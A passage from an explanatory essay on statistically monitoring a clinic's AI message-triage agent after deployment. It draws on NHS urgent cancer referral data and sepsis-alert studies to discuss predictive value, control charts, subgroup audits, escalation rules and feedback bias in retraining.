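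Referrals rose from 902,943 in the first year to 2,374,718 in 2019/20, and the cancers found through them rose from about 98,000 to 157,000. That is roughly one extra cancer for every 25 extra referrals. But cancer also became more common. Excluding the referrals and cancers that this growth would have produced anyway, the rate is roughly one in 37, or 2.7%. A rule that adds patients with a risk between 3% and 5% should do only slightly better than that. So the fall in the conversion rate seems to be mostly the intended result of accepting more referrals per cancer in order to find more cancers.

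The 2015 guideline does not explain all of this, because referrals grew by an average of 9.4% a year over the whole decade. *Associations between general practice characteristics with use of urgent referrals* found the same trade-off in data from 2013. Practice team characteristics associated with more referrals were generally also associated with lower conversion and higher detection. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, write that NICE based the 3% figure on clinical consensus and that nobody has robustly evaluated the change.

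It is also less clear that patients benefited. According to the UK government's *Technical annex to the 2026 National Cancer Plan* (2026), the share of cancers found at an early stage stayed flat from 2013 to 2020 while referrals kept rising. The share has since reached a record high, 3.5 percentage points above its pre-pandemic level, but lung cancer screening contributed to that increase. However, *Transforming post pandemic cancer services* reports that the share of cancers first diagnosed in an emergency fell from 24% to 19% between 2006 and 2016. I read this as decent evidence that the referral route caught more cancers, but weak evidence that it caught them early enough to help patients.

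The trade failed for at least one cancer, although this is not visible in the national totals. For lung cancer, the conversion rate fell from 26.4% to 12.7% between 2010 and 2023, and the detection rate also fell, from 36.4% to 28.0%. The detection rate may have fallen without doctors missing more lung cancers. Smith and colleagues suggest that some hospitals now send patients straight to a cancer clinic after an abnormal chest X-ray, and these patients lower the detection rate because no family doctor referred them. A clinic would have the same problem calculating its agent's sensitivity if patients could also phone a nurse directly.

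An acceptable average can also hide needless referrals close to the threshold. Nicholson and colleagues give the example of CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. About 9% of women with a result at or above the cutoff of 35 have the disease, but the risk for a woman with a result of exactly 35 is only 1%. The clinic's positive predictive value of 8.3% is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place. To judge that, staff would have to look at the handovers that only just qualified.

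### What a count of handovers hides

Most software reports how often an alert fires, because that number needs no human judgement. The clinic's setting A shows how little it reveals:

| What changes | Handovers a month | Positive predictive value | Urgent messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,160 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% | 2,100 | 5.7% | 80 |
| The base rate halves to 0.5% | 2,080 | 4.3% | 10 |
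| Specificity falls from 90% to 88% | 2,556 | 7.0% | 20 |
| An update makes the agent hand over less (sensitivity 80%, specificity 95%) | 1,150 | 13.9% | 40 |

The number of handovers depends mainly on false alarms, which make up eleven twelfths of the total. When misses quadruple, handovers fall by less than 3%, a drop that an ordinary quiet week could also cause. A tripwire that caught no urgent messages would still produce 1,980 handovers.

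The case in the last row is the most dangerous because the clinic would probably welcome it. Staff open half as many messages, and a larger share of them are urgent, but the number of missed patients doubles. A rise in positive predictive value therefore needs as much investigation as a fall.

### A monitoring plan for the clinic

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The clinic can build a workable plan from four measures, each of which detects changes that the others miss.

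The clinic should keep a fixed set of test messages, with agreed answers, and rerun it whenever the model, prompt or code changes. The set should include past misses, harmless messages that resemble them, and every decisive cue. Because the messages stay the same, any lasting change in the score must come from the agent. The clinic should compare the old and new versions message by message. If the new version catches four fewer urgent messages overall, it may have caught six that the old one missed but missed ten that the old one caught, and someone should read those ten. The clinic should also rerun the set every month, even if it has changed nothing itself, in case the supplier has changed something. It should add new misses to a separate set so that scores on the original remain comparable.

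A fixed set can't detect changes in what patients write, so the clinic also needs a control chart, which is a graph of the monthly positive predictive value with limits it would rarely cross by chance. With 2,160 handovers a month, limits of three standard errors run from about 6.5% to 10.1%. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the monthly value would drop below the lower limit in the first month about 95% of the time. If sensitivity fell only to 80%, this would take about 20 months on average. A CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of the monthly shortfalls, would detect the smaller fall in about five months with common settings.

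The chart can show a change without identifying its cause. Lower sensitivity and a lower base rate both reduce the plotted value, but the drop in sensitivity leaves 80 patients without help, while the drop in base rate leaves 10. Regular audits of the messages the agent kept instead of escalating help distinguish the two causes. A random sample of 300 of these messages would contain at least one miss about 74% of the time if sensitivity had fallen, and about 15% of the time if the base rate had fallen.

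If staff have changed their standard, all of these live figures will move together. To check for that, the clinic can mix 100 old handovers into the staff's queue once a year, without the original verdicts, and see whether staff reach the same verdicts again.

### Separate figures by language and patient group

A tripwire can work poorly for one group of patients even when its overall sensitivity is high. If a tenth of the clinic's messages are in Spanish, about 20 of the 200 urgent ones will be too. If the agent caught 10 of those 20 and 170 of the other 180, its sensitivity would still be 90%, but half of the urgent messages it missed would be in Spanish.

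The monthly chart would probably not reveal this. The Spanish messages would produce about 208 handovers, 4.8% of them urgent, which is above the lower limit of 2.6% for so few handovers. NHS England's *Urgent suspected cancer referrals* dashboard publishes rates by age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, with an interval around each, and pools three years of data where it can because some groups are small. The clinic can similarly pool data from several quarters. It can also translate its fixed test set to compare the two languages on identical cases, without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

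Positive predictive value can differ between groups even when they are treated equally. It will usually be higher for older patients because more of them are seriously ill. When Wong, Currey and colleagues compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, the sepsis model's performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. It is fairer to compare the share of urgent messages caught in each group.

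### Who decides, and what the agent does meanwhile

The clinic should write down in advance which results force a decision. Otherwise, busy staff will find reasons to wait. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting medical AI, gives the example of a quarterly review, with a new validation if the base rate shifts by more than 10% or the model's ranking accuracy falls below 0.72. The length of the review period matters as much as the percentage. Even if the clinic could count every urgent message, chance alone would move a monthly total of 200 by more than 10% about one month in seven. It would move a quarterly total of 600 by more than 10% only about once in 75 quarters.

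The clinic's own rules might look like this:

| Result | Who decides | What the agent does until then |
|---|---|---|
| A new version misses a decisive cue in the fixed set | Clinical lead | The old version keeps running |
| Positive predictive value leaves its limits, in either direction | Clinical lead, within a week | Keeps running, while staff double the audit of kept messages |
| An audit or hospital record reveals a missed emergency | Clinician on duty, the same day | Hands over every message that mentions that symptom |
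| Handovers exceed staff time for three days | Clinical lead | Sorts the queue by estimated risk, with the threshold unchanged |
| The tripwire stops giving usable answers | Anyone on duty | Stops replying, and passes messages to staff |

When the Michigan hospital disabled its sepsis alert, nurses and doctors were still looking after every patient. But if the clinic disabled its tripwire and left the agent running, the agent would answer all 200 urgent messages itself, so the clinic has to stop the agent too. Staff would then need about 1,670 hours a month to read the 20,000 messages, and the clinic can spare only 200 hours. It therefore needs a fallback that takes less staff time and that it has already tested, such as a form that lets the agent move appointments while staff read anything with free text.

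Somebody also has to notice problems that no rule anticipated, as the nurses did at Michigan. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report a concern and telling them what came of it, since people who never hear back may stop reporting.

### Acting on alerts changes the data

The clinic will eventually want to recalibrate its agent on its own records, but the tripwire will already have changed those records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that a model looks worse the more harm it prevents, because when early treatment succeeds, the case looks harmless in the records.

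Suppose the clinic counts a message as urgent only if the patient later needed hospital care, and that prompt treatment kept 40 of the 180 patients out of hospital. The observed positive predictive value is 140 of 2,160, or 6.5%. To recover the true value, the clinic has to add back the harm that the handovers prevented:

$$\text{true value} = \text{observed value} + \frac{\text{harms prevented per message}}{\text{handovers per message}} = 0.065 + \frac{0.002}{0.108} = 0.083$$

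An agent retrained on the uncorrected records would underestimate the danger of the 40 patients' symptoms. It would then escalate fewer messages like theirs, and some of the patients who sent those messages would come to harm.

Bias can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert look correct whether or not the patient had sepsis. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the old version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so the earlier rates may contain the same bias.

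The direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random and see what happens. This gives clean data, but Ansari and colleagues note the ethical objection to doing it once staff rely on the alerts. A clinic could hardly ignore chest pain to get a better estimate. The payments agent has more freedom to experiment, since it could release a few flagged payments under \$50 at random without review and count how many go wrong, at a cost of a few dollars each.

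Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the prevented harm statistically instead, from how much the treatment helps and how much more often patients now receive it. In their simulations, this estimate came close to the true accuracy, while the uncorrected positive predictive value was off by about 65%. The method hasn't yet been tested on a live system, and it depends on knowing every factor that affects both who gets treated and who gets ill, which nobody can verify.

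For the clinic, a simpler approach is probably enough. Clinicians can label each message from its text alone, before they know how the patient fared, so successful treatment can't make an urgent message look harmless. Messages the agent kept are also less affected, because no handover changed what happened to those patients. The retraining data should include the audited sample of kept messages, weighted by how many messages each one represents, because the agent's handovers contain no examples of the urgent messages it missed.
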